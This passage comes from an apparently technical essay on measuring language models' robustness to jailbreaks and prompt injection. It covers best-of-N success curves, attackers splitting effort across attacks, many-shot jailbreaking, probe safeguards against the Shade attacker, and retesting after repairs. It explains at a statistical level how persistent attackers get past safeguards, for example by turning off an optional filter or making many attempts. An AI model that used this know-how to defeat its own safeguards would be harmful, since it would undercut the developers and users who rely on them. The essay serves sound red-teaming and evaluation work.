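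The attacker does not need to know in advance which attack is best. With m attacks, splitting effort e equally among them achieves at least S_a(e/m) for every attack a. Suppose an attacker divides 10,000 attempts per request among ten attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which is random letter changes. The 1,000 attempts using letter changes should succeed on about 63% of requests by themselves, compared with 78% if all 10,000 used them. Because the curve rises so slowly, splitting the effort lowers the success rate by only about 15 points, and any success from the other nine attacks reduces that loss.

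An attacker can also switch methods from one request to the next. If two attacks break different halves of the requests, each attack's curve levels off at 50%, but someone who uses both breaks every request. Testers who try several attacks should therefore publish the share of requests that at least one attack broke, along with each attack's curve and the total effort.

The measured curve is a lower limit only for attackers who have the same access as the tester and spend at least as much effort. Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same, but an attacker could not do so in a product where the filter is always on. A judge's false alarms can also push the measured curve above the attack's true success rate, in which case the curve is not a lower limit for any attacker.

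## Choosing a count or a curve, and retesting after a repair

A developer who knows how often attacks succeed still has to decide whether to release the model, what to repair and when a repair is finished. These decisions need different numbers:

| Decision | Number to use |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model that an attacker may try 1,000 times | ASR@1,000 |
| How many victims to expect if each faces one attempt | Average p |
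| Which of two models to deploy when the attacker's budget is unknown | Both success curves, over the plausible budgets |
| How many repairs to plan | Number of causes above a stated rate |
| Whether a repair is finished | Failure rate from that cause, before and after |

Recent tests of prompt injection show how far these numbers can diverge. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, in the hope that the agent will obey it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results for Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, which here take the place of requests. Some runs used probes, an extra safeguard that checks what the agent reads for hidden instructions. These are the results for a new, stronger version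 of Shade, with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

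If the 200 attempts are interchangeable, the share of successful attempts is ASR@1 and the share of broken scenarios is ASR@200. For Opus 5, the probes cut ASR@1 to a fifth of its old value and left ASR@200 at 100%. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent reads it once and p is the same as in the test, the probes reduce the expected number of hijacked agents from about 909 to 182. They protect a company much less if an attacker can make 200 attempts on its agent.

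Against the older, weaker version of Shade, the probes reduced Opus 5's successful attempts from 2.68% to 0.39% and its broken scenarios from 27 to 11. The number of broken scenarios fell this time because p was low enough that all 200 attempts failed in many scenarios.

### One cause behind many failures

The 38 scenarios broken on Fable 5.1 had a common source, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 that answers requests when a classifier suspects hacking. Anthropic traced every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test to an answer from Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The success curve would have looked the same if 38 unrelated flaws had been responsible.

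Removing the fallback might not remove all the failures, though. The classifier passed on some requests, so those that Fable 5.1 answered are not a random sample, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of the others. Opus 4.8 may also have several weaknesses, which would need separate repairs.

### What engineers gain from a count

A fault on a list can have an owner, a priority and a closing date, and a team can see whether the list is getting shorter. An engineer can't do much with an ASR@1,000 of 89%. If a fault causes failures only sometimes, its entry should include the failure rate, and the team should agree in advance how low that rate must go. If a fault used to cause a failure once in 200 attempts, it takes about 600 attempts without a failure to show that the rate has fallen at all, and about 6,000 to show that it has fallen tenfold.

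The list also lets a team estimate what each repair would achieve. The tester changes every failure from one cause in the log to a refusal and redraws the curve. In Anthropic's test of browser agents, for example, attackers made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Of these, 21 came through fallback models. Counting those 21 as refusals would lower the rate from 2.6% to 0.7%. This is a best case, because the repaired system would still have to respond to those requests, and its new responses might also be failures.

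### What a threshold leaves out

The argument for the curve is that counting only the requests above a threshold discards most of what the tester measured. Suppose two models each have 40 requests with a p above 1 in 1,000, but p is 0.2% for all 40 on the first model and 50% for all 40 on the second. With ten attempts at each request, a tester would expect to break fewer than one of the 40 on the first model and practically all of them on the second.

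A tester can also draw a curve without knowing why the model failed or settling which failures share a cause. This helps when deciding whether to release a model, since working out the causes may take weeks. But a curve doesn't identify the separate faults that a team could assign to engineers to fix.

The count and the curve are compatible, and publishing both mostly adds the work of grouping failures by cause. The count should include only causes above a stated rate, because a test can't show how many rarer ones remain.

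### A combined report

Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining success explicitly, giving competing attacks the same number of answers, validating the judge and reporting cumulative failure over repeated attempts. They add that validation should cover the whole procedure, including any step that picks one answer out of many. With a fault count and intervals added, the report on an invented model might look like this:

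| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, system prompt, filters and dates of the test |
| Attack | Random letter changes, with a new conversation for every attempt |
| Requests | 200, of which the developers have seen 100 |
| Attempt budget | 1,000 per request, without stopping at a failure |
| Judge | Name, definition of a failure, measured error rates and extent of human review |
| Success curve | 9% at 1 attempt (7–11%), 41% at 10 (36–46%), 74% at 100 (69–79%), 89% at 1,000 (85–94%) |
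| Requests with p above 1 in 100 | 140 of 200, or 70% (64–76%) |
| Causes found | 5, which explain 131 of the 140 requests; 9 requests unexplained |

The ranges are 95% intervals for other requests of the same kind. The threshold is 1 in 100 because a request at that rate produces about ten failures in 1,000 attempts, enough for a rough estimate of p. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the tester would expect only one failure from a borderline request and could easily misclassify it.

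Leaving out the name of the attack is most misleading when the results are good. In June 2026, after 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed in one case, the software developer Willison (2026) warned that this gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Even if all 6,000 had been independent attempts with the same attack, they would have shown only that its average p was below about 0.05%.

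### A repair that divides every p by ten

Suppose developers retrain a model and every p falls to a tenth of its old value. When p is small, (1 − p/10)^(10N) is almost equal to (1 − p)^N, so an attacker regains the old success rate with about ten times as many attempts. (The multiple is higher for very easy requests. If p was 50%, it is 13.5.)

In the first invented set from the forecasting section, the unbroken share is about 1.69 × N^(−0.4) at large N. Dividing every p by ten has the same effect as replacing N with N/10, which multiplies the unbroken share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. At 1,000 attempts, the share rises from about 11% to 27%. The exponent doesn't change, so on logarithmic axes the line moves up but keeps its slope.

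Now compare this with a repair that sets p to zero on 18% of the requests, chosen regardless of difficulty, and leaves the rest alone. The table shows the exact ASR for each case:

| Attempts | Before repair | Every p divided by ten | p set to zero on 18% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.9% | 7% |
| 10 | 41% | 8% | 33% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 74% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 79% |
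| 100,000 | 98% | 96% | 81% |

Dividing every p by ten protects much better than setting some to zero when an attacker has ten attempts. With 10,000 attempts, setting some to zero is better because it caps ASR at 82%. At 1,000 attempts, the two repairs give almost the same ASR, so a tester who reported only ASR@1,000 would call them equally good.

A count at one threshold can hide the difference too. The share of requests with a p above 1 in 1,000 falls from 88% to 70% if every p is divided by ten, or to 72% if some are set to zero. At a threshold of 1 in 10, the share falls from 30% to zero in the first case and to 25% in the second.

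A tester can distinguish the repairs with few attempts by retesting the easy requests. A request that used to produce about 20 failures in 100 attempts should now produce about two if every p has fallen tenfold, and either none or about 20 if the other repair was made.

How much a tenfold reduction in p helps depends on what happens to attackers while they keep trying. If nobody is watching, an automated attack needs ten times as many attempts on average. Suppose instead that the provider has a 0.1% chance of detecting each failed attempt and stopping the attacker for good. The attacker then succeeds before being stopped 91% of the time if p is 1%, and 50% of the time if p is 0.1%.

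Retraining alone is unlikely to reduce p to exactly zero, because a model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Removing a tool that an attack needs could make it zero. For practical purposes, a p of one in a billion is as good as zero.

### Many-shot attacks and the slope

Researchers have asked whether safety training only shifts an attack's power law or also changes its exponent, but the best-known evidence concerns a different curve. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that puts many invented dialogues into one prompt. In these dialogues, an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model tends to continue the pattern when it reaches the real question. If n is the number of examples in the prompt and P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, they found that, on average:

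−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

When K is zero, this is a power law with exponent α, and C sets the line's height, which they call the intercept. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. The same was true when they trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten bad examples. The trained models were less likely to give a harmful answer to a prompt with no examples, but adding examples still made a harmful answer more likely.

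If α is 0.3, for instance, doubling C means the attacker needs about ten times as many examples to reach the same P. This delays the attack but doesn't prevent it unless the developer also limits prompt length. Anil and colleagues note that an attacker can undo some of the gain by combining the examples with another attack.

Ackerman and Panickssery later got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks followed by a proper response. The line became flatter on all four of their test sets. On three, adding bad examples to the prompt no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, they projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 bad examples, which would need a prompt about four times as long as their set-up allowed.

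The length of the training attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 or 65 bad examples, depending on the type of attack, and tested on up to 48. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and, in their supervised training experiment, tested on up to 30. The newer result therefore shows that training can flatten the line within the range of lengths it covers, at least on a small model, but it is weaker evidence about longer prompts.

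Neither study shows how training affects a best-of-N success curve. Both plot the negative log-likelihood of a chosen answer against the number of examples in one prompt, whereas a best-of-N curve plots ASR against the number of attempts. The exponents also arise differently. In a many-shot attack, the chance of a harmful answer rises as the prompt gets longer, whereas the best-of-N exponent comes from differences in p between requests. Biroli found that safety training widened those differences, which suggests that training can change the best-of-N exponent.

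### Retesting on the same requests

After a repair, the tester should resend every original request, including those that never failed. Retesting only the failures makes even a useless repair look good. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 1% chance of failing per attempt, and the tester tries each one ten times. About 96 will fail at least once. If the tester tries those 96 another ten times each without any repair, only about nine will fail again, an apparent improvement of 90%.

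A retest should use the same judge, attack and number of attempts, but newly drawn augmentations. Reusing the old ones may show only that the model now refuses a few particular strings. If the old model is still available, it is best to retest it alongside the repaired one, because the test itself may have changed. Anthropic reports that some of Gray Swan's earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning, after a change in the default settings. Anyone comparing new results with the old figures could have mistaken that error for a change in the model.

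As when comparing two models, the tester should pair the results by request. Suppose that, out of 159 requests, 100 broke before the repair and 80 after it, with 70 breaking both times, 30 only before and 10 only after. ASR fell by 12.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 5 to 20 points. Treating the tests as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, 2 to 23 points. If the tester has made many attempts at each request, comparing the estimates of p from before and after the repair gives more detail. This is especially useful when nearly every request breaks both times, as with the probes on Opus 5.

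### Retesting on new requests

A repaired model may do better on the old requests than on others, because the developers may have trained it on them. To check for this, the tester can split the requests in half at the start, test both halves and show the developers only one. If ASR after the repair has fallen from 74% to 30% on the half they saw but only to 65% on the other, most of the improvement is specific to the requests they worked on. The tester should also write some new requests after the repair, in case the hidden half has leaked.

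Retraining can also make the model worse elsewhere. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one continuation less likely must make others more likely, and these may lead to a different harmful answer. The model also uses the same parameters for every request, so an adjustment for one subject can affect another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in longer conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Opus 5.5 is a new model, not Opus 5 with a single repair, so these results don't show what caused the changes.

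A safeguard outside the model can also have side effects. Anthropic's classifier passes suspected hacking requests to Opus 4.8 to prevent misuse. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, this rerouting exposed Fable 5.1's users to a model that followed the injected instructions about nine times in ten.

With hundreds of requests, some estimates of p will rise by chance. When Anthropic added probes to Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the older Shade's success rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from four to seven. The difference is about four successes in 8,000 attempts, which chance can easily explain. To find out whether p has increased for a particular request, the tester should make new attempts at that request and leave out the results that first drew attention to it.

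The retest should include harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect success curve. Ackerman and Panickssery used 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 that only looked dangerous. After their training, the model refused fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the harmful ones.

### Reporting practice in 2026

Some developers now publish results at several attempt budgets, mainly for prompt injection. Gray Swan built one benchmark with developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from entries to its public competitions. Anthropic's September card gives these success rates:

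| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The conditions may not have been equal, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on, while the other companies' public services may or may not have included extra safeguards.

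Fifteen is a small number of attempts, and the figures for Fable 5.1 come from only five successes in 7,124 attempts. They show that the success rate was low, but they can't be used to forecast results at 1,000 attempts. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 on 22 September and, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On every prompt injection test in its card, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better.

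Earlier tests allowed more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Three points are enough to show that the targets differed in difficulty, since a p of 4.7% on every target would have produced 99% at 100 attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported results for an agent that operates a graphical interface. ASR was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% at 200. These tests differ from the September ones, so the figures don't form a trend.

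Companies reported prompt injection results differently in spring 2026. VentureBeat compared their safety documents and found that Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts on two other tests. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

When a test has few scenarios, counting successful attempts can rank two models in the opposite order from counting scenarios with at least one success. Anthropic's September card includes a test of computer use with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Five attacks succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, while two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore looks better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios. Anthropic rightly attributes the difference in attempts to noise.

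For harmful requests made directly by a user, Anthropic still often publishes only an average. It gave Mythos 5.1 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, and reported a refusal rate of 90.3%, which means the model did not refuse in 59 of the 610 attempts. Those 59 attempts could have come from as few as six requests, as with model A, or from as many as 59, which would be closer to model B. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how many of the 61 requests had at least one attempt that the model did not refuse.
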